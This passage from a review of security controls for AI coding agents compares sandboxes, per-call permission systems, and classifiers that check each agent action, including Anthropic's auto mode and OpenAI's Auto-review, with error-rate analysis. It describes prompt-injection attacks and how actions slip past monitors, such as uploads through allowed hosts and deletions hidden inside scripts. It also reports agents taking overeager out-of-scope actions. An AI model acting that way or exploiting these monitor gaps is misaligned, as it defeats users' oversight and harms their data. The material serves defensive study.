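
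Mehta and Agarwal sum up the lesson as "The environment is the policy." The first two incidents support this well, since the boundary would have stopped the agent whatever it intended. The shutdown supports it less well, because the agent had valid access and used it on a machine it could legitimately reach. Microsoft therefore had to return to judging individual actions. The agent can now read freely, needs approval to change anything, and cannot delete. The planned guard would let low-risk changes through after considering the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

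Mehta and Agarwal give no count of incidents before and after the redesign. Customers may also run the agent with looser limits than the article suggests. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* lists unrestricted internet access as the default mode, though it recommends a controlled network for production.

### AgentBouncer: deciding on each system call

Fixed limits have a weakness, because the right limit depends on the task. An agent that a user asks to change the command line's settings may need to edit `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever a command line opens. An agent updating a README has no reason to touch it. AgentBouncer makes the decision while the tool is running:

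1. The kernel pauses a system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the agent's environment.
2. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a resource and, for files, a mode, such as "open `/dev/null` for writing".
3. It looks for an earlier decision from the same run, a match among 60 standing permissions, or an earlier permission for the whole folder.
4. If it finds none, a language model judges the call from the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model refuses unsafe calls however necessary they seem. The less necessary a call looks, the surer the model must be that it is safe.
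5. A refused call fails with a permission error, while the rest of the tool keeps running. The agent receives a note about the refusal.

On average, the kernel forwards 28,167 decisions per task, and only 7.8 of them reach the language model. A system call shows only a numerical address, so installing a package and sending stolen data can look the same at the kernel level. Network requests therefore go through a proxy that decrypts them.

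Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: text in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script and a tampered repository. AgentBouncer cut the share of successful attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its programming tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. In the `validate_patch` case, AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its work. A rival system that kills a process after detecting a harmful event also detected this attack, but only after the file had been deleted.

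Joos and Pradel also tried the 60 standing permissions without the language model. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of tasks. They take this as evidence that static limits don't suit open-ended work. The comparison puts static limits at a disadvantage, though, because the permissions didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair. An ordinary coding sandbox allows this.

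Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that don't look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five of the 20 attempts to plant malicious code in `~/.bashrc` also worked. The language model received the name of the file the tool was trying to write to but not the text, so here too the harmful content was missing from the record.

### AC4A: permissions for interfaces and web pages

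A host allowlist can admit or exclude a calendar website, but it can't limit an agent to the calendar for June. An agent that works through a browser may also have no typed interface, only a page of buttons. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources an agent tries to reach. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as the June 2026 calendar with "read".

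For a programming interface, the application supplies a function that works out from a call's arguments which resources it needs. AC4A then subtracts the resources the user has granted for that action. If *N* is the set needed and *H₁, …, Hₙ* are the sets granted, the call goes ahead only if

*N \ (H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ) = ∅*.

Suppose the agent requests events from January 1 to February 15, and the application divides permissions by month. If the user has granted access only to January, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for February is missing.

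AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of a web page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers any listed part the agent lacks permission for. An agent with permission to read June in an Outlook calendar could see that month but not July, and the button for saving an event stayed covered. On the travel site Expedia, an agent could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that flight. The same permissions applied whether the agent used the page or the programming interface.

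Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered the refusals in these demonstrations, which show that the mechanism works on real sites but don't measure how often it stops attacks or blocks legitimate work. The web version also departs from default deny, since any part of a page that the file doesn't mention stays visible. Permissions can also be broad. A permission to change an event on a given day can also let the agent delete another event on that day, and it lasts until the user removes it. AC4A can't yet express a rule such as "pay only if the total is under $200", which the typed refund tool handles with one field.

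### Refused requests as a signal

If legitimate work rarely hits the limits, a blocked attempt to reach an unlisted host or access a forbidden file can serve as a warning. This warning doesn't depend on how the agent described its action, and it can expose a malicious tool even when the call to it looked normal.

Harmless programs also hit the limits. The command `ls`, which lists files, often opens `/etc/passwd` to look up the names of file owners. If the kernel refuses, `ls` prints their numeric IDs instead and carries on. Joos and Pradel found that this lookup accounted for 78.95% of false alarms in runs that contained an attack. In runs without one, AgentBouncer refused something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result. False alarms are therefore more of a problem for people reading the alerts than for the agent.

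The problem is worse when attacks are rare. AgentBouncer flagged 93% of harmful tool calls in the attack tests. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful. At these rates, about 9 harmful calls and 342 harmless ones would trigger alerts, so only 1 alert in 38 would be real. If the `/etc/passwd` lookups made up the same share of those false alarms, ignoring them would raise this to about 1 in 9. But an attacker may want that file too, and ignoring the lookups would also remove the alert for that attempt.

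OpenAI adds context to the alerts by logging what the Codex proxy allowed and denied, along with the user's request, the tool calls and any approvals. When security software reports something unusual, another agent reads these logs and helps the security team separate expected behavior and honest mistakes from cases that need action. OpenAI also uses the number of blocks to find limits that need adjusting, since a rule that constantly stops ordinary work may be wrong.

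Isolation can also hide activity from the people watching for it. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, ran in a virtual machine that companies' security software couldn't inspect. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Upkeep, coarse limits and permitted hosts

Critics point out that lists of files and hosts need constant maintenance. GitHub and the main package registries use large ranges of IP addresses that change often, and Microsoft warns that a firewall with an outdated list breaks the agent. Microsoft offers settings that send this traffic around the customer's network, but calls them transitional and recommends firewalls that recognize hosts by name. In AC4A, a redesigned web page can make a configuration file obsolete, which Sharma and Grossman consider their system's biggest practical limitation.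 They wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, and suggest that other outsiders could share the work.

Sandboxes also take a lot of code to build. *Harness Engineering* puts the amount at several thousand lines in the agents that have their own. Developers can write less by reusing established software, which may also be safer. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products have been dependable, while a proxy it wrote itself failed.

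A harder problem is that these limits can be too coarse. *ContractWarden* (2026) notes that the usual Linux mechanisms limit resources but don't automatically express a rule such as "after reading this file, stop sending data out". Zheng and colleagues studied the instructions that 64 software projects give to agents. They found 1,127 rules whose violations software could in principle observe, but only 26.4% of these named everything needed to enforce them. The rest depended on the project or the current task. For instance, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't become a fixed rule until someone identifies the command that runs the tests.

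Some systems combine fixed limits with decisions made during the run. *Sandlock* (2026) has the kernel enforce static rules about files and network ports and sends only the remaining questions to a supervisor. In ActPlane, the agent reads the project and writes precise rules, such as one that blocks `git commit` until the tests have passed, and the kernel enforces them. The agent can add limits this way but can't loosen those loaded before it started. A refusal comes with an explanation instead of just an error code. In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules loaded in advance prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without them. However, a rule that names `git commit` still depends on the form of the command and doesn't cover a different program that does the same thing.

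The most serious objection is that an agent can leak data through the hosts it is allowed to reach. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the data through because the host was permitted, so the upload didn't trigger the alert that a refused request would have.

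Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available at that host. It added a second check that passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Microsoft's handles similarly tie each credential to one destination and operation. Both methods restrict which requests get through, but they add rules to maintain, and neither checks whether a request with the right credential, destination and operation is a good idea.

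## The case for general tools with an automatic check on every action

Whether an action is a good idea depends on what the user asked for, which a list of permitted hosts or fields doesn't include. A third group of designers would therefore let the agent keep its command line and have another model judge each action against the user's request before it runs.

Supporters of general tools point to the variety of real work and to jobs that run while nobody is watching. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three companies that use auto mode, the system of automatic checks in Anthropic's Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three code changes to review. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, recalls that maintaining lists of approved commands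 by hand was tedious. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are better evidence of what customers want than of how well the checks work.

Agents may also need a command line less often than supporters think. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on 45 tasks after the experimenters removed the shell from Claude Code. That result covers one model and one set of tasks, and may not apply to jobs like Nuro's overnight research, where the agent has to run experiments.

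### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic divides tool calls into three tiers:

1. *Read-only tools.* Tools on a fixed list, such as those that read files or search code, run at once because they cannot change anything. Commands that match a user's own permission rules also run at once, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every `python` command.
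2. *Edits inside the project.* The agent can write and change files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits in version control.
3. *Everything else.* Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

Most actions never reach the classifier because the list of read-only tools or the rule about the project folder settles them first. The list and the rule amount to a narrow action format. A file-reading tool can't delete a branch whatever its arguments, and an edit includes a path that the harness can compare with the project folder. Auto mode therefore draws on both of the rival views, using restricted formats for most actions and a model's judgment for the rest.

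The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. The action runs if the filter allows it; otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the work from the first.

The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action would do, regardless of how the agent words it. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. More than twenty rules describe what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create.

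According to Anthropic's documentation, users can override some of these rules but not others. The ban on sending sensitive data outside applies even if the user asks the agent to send it. The user can override the rule against force-pushing, which overwrites history on a shared server, with a message that specifically describes that action. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. By the same reasoning, the classifier should block the remote deletion that followed the request to "clean up old branches".

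### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out tool results, and it also leaves out the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user approved the action earlier.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. A version that read only tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because without the user's request it could not distinguish, for example, a wanted deletion from an unwanted one.

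According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or leak code depending on where the code goes.

The agent itself still reads tool results, so a planted instruction can mislead it. A separate probe scans the results first and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. To do harm, an attacker must get an instruction past the probe, get the agent to follow it, and get the resulting action past the classifier.

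Delegation creates another gap, because a helper agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does can look authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, and again on the helper's full list of actions before the helper returns its results. If the second check flags a problem, the system passes the results on with a warning.

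### What happens after a denial

When the check blocks an action, the session continues. The harness returns the reason to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running as an unattended program, the harness ends the process instead.

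This makes false alarms less disruptive, since most require only one retry from the agent. It also gives an agent that is pursuing a harmful goal several attempts before a person hears about it.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on its employees' tool calls, real overeager actions, and data thefts it generated for the test.

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
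| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 10 of 10,000 calls were overeager actions of the kind in the test, the quick filter alone would catch about 9 of them and raise 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage would reduce the false alarms to 40, but the classifier would then catch about 8 overeager actions.

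The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly.

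### Approval fatigue

Auto mode replaces a person who answers permission prompts, so its value depends on how well people answer them. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, Claude Code's users approved 97% of prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests they give plans more thought.

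Research from outside Anthropic describes the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they become less careful over time, click through familiar prompts, and sometimes skip the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of them, actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains.

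Anthropic measured the problem in a study with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding exercise. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

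| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers also became less watchful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistaken approval would not have harmed them. Developers whose own work is at risk may read more carefully, though probably not six times as carefully. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate in March makes it unlikely that the checker scored well by blocking too much, but Anthropic measured that rate on an earlier version and on different commands.

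Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

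Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar checker for Codex in April 2026, but placed it at a different point in the system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex runs most actions in a sandbox without review. A second agent reviews only the agent's requests to act outside the sandbox and decides whether to allow them.

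In an illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox handles 9,280 and an automatic reviewer examines the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way forward after 4 of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions.

The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives user messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to look up facts such as who owns a file, though it may read planted text when it does.

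After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Its turn ends after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that action for one retry, but the reviewer still checks the retry.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved themselves. If the users were right to approve them all, its false-alarm rate on those requests was 0.9%, but Trębacz and colleagues name tired reviewers as a reason for building the system. On synthetic cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real actions.

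### Tests against attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were much more malicious than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

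Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex from a company called Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded, without a checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The table is better evidence about the models than about their checkers. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. Moving Codex from full access to Auto-review cut its attack success rate by more than two-thirds. The designers tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published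 the results.

Willison (2026), who had predicted that insecure coding agents would cause a disaster that year, writes that he would love to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic, which had a product to launch, ran or commissioned every test of auto mode described so far.

### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Researchers outside the companies have found much higher miss rates, mostly by choosing harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each test environment contained similar items that belonged to other people or were outside the request. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful actions.

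More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files inside the project. When the command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data wasn't available, the agent often edited the file where the test environment kept its records instead. A project that contains only source code would be less exposed, but many projects also hold settings that control live systems. The classifier did poorly even on the actions it examined, with a miss rate of 70.3% and a false-alarm rate of 31.9%.

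Ji and colleagues note that their rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why checkers fail on the same requests. During the original runs, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93%, and the checker in Qwen Code, another coding agent, approved 80%. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

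The main problem was missing information in the requests. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have known about it. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that only the user's own files count. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and component, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

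| Checker | Misses, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also improved, and none proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated all the tasks with the added sentence. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave out some details.

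Tool results also helped once the limits were clear. A command that cancels a job by number doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate test of nine models with the limits stated, adding tool results cut misses on such cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore has a measurable drawback. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test tool results containing an attacker's instructions, the danger Anthropic is trying to avoid.

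### Checking effects before they become permanent

As with the `validate_patch` tool, harm can come from code that the checker never reads. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but the project's build file defines "clean" and could make it delete the source code. Anthropic's classifier can evaluate a script that the agent wrote during the session, since the text appears in a tool call, but only the name appears for a script that was already in the project.

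Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, keep the general-purpose tool and change what the checker reads. Their system, Caper, handles each command in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's environment.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled and holds back the output.
3. It gives a language model a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the network and reads of stored passwords.
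4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks when auto mode decided whether to allow the action, and in 6.9% when Caper decided instead. Caper also blocked fewer of the harmless versions (2.0%, against 3.9% for auto mode). Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier in this test, so the results show the value of the extra information, not the quality of Anthropic's own model.

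Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins in the researchers' own harness, compared with 1.0% with the report. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the environment, such as an email or a deletion on a shared server, so these still have to be blocked or simulated during the trial run. A program that behaves differently the next time it runs could pass the check.

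### One fallible model guarding another

Skeptics point out that this approach uses one language model to guard another, and that both make mistakes. A schema always gives the same verdict on the same value. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review trades predictability for flexibility. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't offer it as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

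Using a stronger model as the checker doesn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues replaced each product's checker with a more capable model from the same company. Codex and Qwen Code missed no fewer actions. Claude Code missed 1 of 24 instead of 10, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a different set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

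Supporters reply that the realistic alternative to an automatic check is a person who has stopped reading the actions they approve. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. The study of 1,053 testers suggests that few people keep reviewing carefully for long, at least when the work isn't their own. The supporters' argument is convincing for clearly dangerous commands.

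It is less convincing as an argument against the other two views, because a tired reviewer isn't the only alternative to a classifier. The companies in Vorwerck's account combine methods. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, and Gusto, a business software company, sends requests to outside services through a proxy with its own limits. One of Gusto's engineers still checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on production systems.

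When a request is ambiguous, the user knows what they meant, but no classifier can work it out. Asking the user to approve a hundred commands is a poor way to find out. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the limits in the request or in a lasting policy, and asking the user when those limits are unclear. Users might pay more attention to a question about limits at the start of a job than to another request to approve a command. How often they reject plans suggests this, although some of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

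## Do narrower formats make harmful actions easier to detect?

Stating the limits of a request gives the checker information it lacked. Supporters of typed actions expect a similar gain from changing the action's format. How much either change can help depends on how much the records of harmful and harmless actions differ.

### The most that any checker can achieve

Let *H(r)* be the share of harmful actions that produce the record *r*, and *B(r)* the share of harmless actions that do. For any set of records, we can compare the share of harmful actions that fall in the set with the share of harmless ones. The *total variation distance* between the two groups is the largest such difference over all possible sets. It equals

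*d = ½ Σᵣ |H(r) − B(r)|*,

which adds up the differences for every possible record and halves the total. The distance is 0 when the two groups produce the same records in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no records in common.

A checker's *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that it blocks or flags, or 1 minus its miss rate. A checker that decides from the record alone in effect picks a set of records to flag. Its catch rate is the share of harmful actions in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones. Since *d* is the largest difference that any set can give,

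*catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d*.

Deciding at random whether to flag some records doesn't help, because the result is only an average of the results from flagging several fixed sets. A checker reaches the bound by flagging exactly the records that are more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones.

Some invented figures for the shared-branch example show how a change of tools can move the bound. Suppose that an agent has a command line and its actions leave three kinds of record:

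| What the checker sees | Share of harmless actions | Share of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| A script whose text isn't in the record | 30% | 60% |
| A command that deletes a shared branch | 2% | 30% |
| Anything else | 68% | 10% |

The distance is 0.58. A checker that flags scripts and deletions catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 32% of the harmless ones, a gap of 58 percentage points. A checker that flags only deletions catches 30% of the harmful actions and flags 2% of the harmless ones. No rule based on these records can achieve a gap larger than 58 points.

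Now suppose that scripts can't reach the shared server and that people delete shared branches themselves. To delete one, an agent has to make a typed request, which harmless work almost never requires. If 80% of harmful actions are such requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones are, the distance rises to 0.799. The remaining 20% of harmful actions still look like ordinary work.

Reformatting the records cannot increase the distance between the full records. A program that translates each command into labelled fields adds no facts, so if a harmful and a harmless deletion use the same command, they also get the same translation. But real checkers don't extract everything a record contains. For example, a model may fail to notice that `git push origin :old-login` deletes a branch, although the command is unambiguous. The bound also applies to the features a checker extracts, and a clearer format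 can increase the distance between those.

Narrowing an agent's action format helps detection only if it makes harmful and harmless actions look more different to the checker. It can do this by changing which actions the agent takes or by making existing differences easier to read. Narrowing can also make harmful and harmless actions look more alike, for example if a new menu item for deleting branches leaves the branch's name out of the record.

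Published error rates give a rough lower limit on the distance, because the best possible checker does at least as well as the one tested. In Ji and colleagues' study, auto mode's classifier did no better than chance. When Yang and colleagues added the sentence about limits, the catch rate of Claude Code's checker went from 9 percentage points below its false-alarm rate to 90 points above it. The actions and their format stayed the same, so detection can improve a lot without new tools.

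### When harmful actions are rare

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often agents do harm. The table is based on a hypothetical million actions, 100 of them harmful. Its baseline is a checker that misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March tests, and each variation changes only one of these error rates.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
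|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.4% | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 0% | 0.4% | 100 | about 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 17% | 0.04% | 83 | about 400 | 17% |
| 17% | 0.0083% | 83 | about 83 | 50% |

Catching every harmful action barely improves the alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth makes them about eight times as likely to be true. In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

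*pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)*.

When harmful actions are very rare (*p* is tiny), most flagged actions will be harmless unless the false-alarm rate *f* is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. It concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

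The total variation distance alone doesn't capture this effect. Between the first and third rows of the table, the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate grows only from 82.6 to 83.0 points, but the ratio of the two rates rises from about 208 to 2,075. Two formats with nearly the same distance can thus create very different amounts of work for the people who review alarms.

The ratio is highest for records that harmless tasks hardly ever produce. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful actions involve a request that no harmless task needs. A rule that flags this request misses the other 90, but every action it flags is harmful. Making a few harmful effects easy to detect can therefore be worthwhile even if most harmful actions still look like harmless ones, provided that something else limits the damage from the actions the rule misses.

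Safety monitors for agents already produce many false alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of test set and monitor. Depending on the combination, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms came from safe runs. Raising the alarm threshold would not have solved the problem, because true and false alarms often received similar scores. Harmful runs are usually far more common in benchmarks like these than in everyday use, so the share of false alarms could be much higher in practice.

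Yan and colleagues attribute part of the problem of false alarms to how much the structure and format of agents' records vary from task to task. Designers set monitors to flag borderline cases so that they don't miss harm in an unfamiliar form. If so, a uniform format might allow a stricter threshold for alarms. Yan and colleagues didn't test this. They left the monitors unchanged and built a method that sorts the alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first.

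These calculations matter most when a person has to investigate each alarm, and less when a false alarm only makes the agent retry.

### Checking programs against a model of their system calls

Security researchers have worked with narrow models of ordinary software for more than two decades. An attacker who breaks into a mail server can run their own instructions on it, but those instructions need system calls to do damage. In 2001, David Wagner and Drew Dean proposed analyzing a program's source code to model which system calls it can make and in what order. A monitor raises an alarm if the running program makes a call that the model doesn't allow. Because the model covers everything the code can do, normal operation should not trigger an alarm.

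Wagner and Dean also needed to measure how narrow a model was. They used the *average branching factor*, the average number of next calls that would raise no alarm. If *Nₜ* is the set of such calls at step *t* of a run with *T* steps, then

*average branching factor = (|N₁| + |N₂| + … + |N_T|) / T*.

If a run has one acceptable next call at the first step, two at the second and six at the third, its average branching factor is 3. When the average is lower, an intruder has fewer ways to continue unnoticed.

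A program's average branching factor can be much lower under a better model. Many parts of a program may use the same function, and a simple model does not record which part did so. It therefore accepts runs that enter the function from one place and return to another, which the real program cannot do. *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection* (Giffin, 2004) tested a model that tracks where the function must return. For procmail, a program that sorts email, the average branching factor fell from 14.2 to 0.8. The average can be below one because the measure leaves out calls that are of no use to an attacker.

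In a related experiment, Gao, Reiter and Song (*On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*) measured how hard it is for harmful behavior to pass as normal on four web and file-transfer servers. They built models from between four and nine million observed system calls, then searched for the shortest sequence of calls that achieved a given harmful result without raising an alarm. For one version of the Apache web server, that sequence had 28 calls when the model took one earlier step into account. When the model took two or more into account, no such sequence existed.

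The models that remembered more were larger and took more effort to run. Gao and colleagues also assumed that they had observed all normal behavior during training, which ruled out false alarms by definition. Their results show that a narrower model can eliminate look-alikes, but not how often it would interrupt honest work missing from the training data.

These models ignored the arguments of each call, much like a checker that sees the name `delete_file` but not the path. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, therefore modeled the arguments as well. One of their tests looks at the length of a text argument such as a file name. If normal names have an average length *μ* and variance *σ²*, a longer name of length *l* gets the score

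*σ² / (l − μ)²*,

where a low score is suspicious. With an average of 30 characters and a variance of 100, a name of 230 characters would score 0.0025. A typed field makes this kind of estimate unnecessary, because the designer declares the permitted values in advance.

Mutz and colleagues write that an attack whose arguments look the same as normal ones "will not be detected" by their method. In the bound, the distance for such an attack is zero, so no amount of training will help a checker that sees only the arguments.

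The mail server precedent is less encouraging for agents. Wagner and Dean could learn what a program might do by reading its code, but an agent's next action depends on whatever the user has just asked for. According to Mutz and colleagues, some early detection systems modeled users' habits, but researchers turned to programs because people's behavior often changes suddenly and is hard to characterize. An agent with a command line is like a user in this way, so the older results apply better to a refund agent with three tools, which is closer to a program.

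Designers could use the branching factor to compare formats for agents. For the broken lamp in the earlier example, the refund agent had 19,200 acceptable refund calls, while the number of possible commands at a command line has no practical limit. But the measure gives every call the same weight, even though thousands of ways to refund up to $64 to one customer's card are less worrying than a single call that deletes a shared branch. It also doesn't show whether harmful actions look the same as honest ones. A menu with one item has a branching factor of 1, but if honest and dishonest agents use the item equally often and leave the same record, the distance is 0.

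### A benchmark for structured intents

Jing's September 2026 benchmark compares several ways of checking an agent's actions, including structured intents. Its 313 cases consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised harmful actions, 31 attempts to misuse the approval process and 32 deliberate faults in the system.

The attack success rates below cover 117 disguised actions, after Jing excluded five that could not have run on any system. If a version prompts a person to approve an action, Jing counts the action as approved, cautiously assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request.

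| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate on command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Structured intents only | 22.2% (of 18 cases) | 0% |
| Commands and intents, with the full set of checks | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

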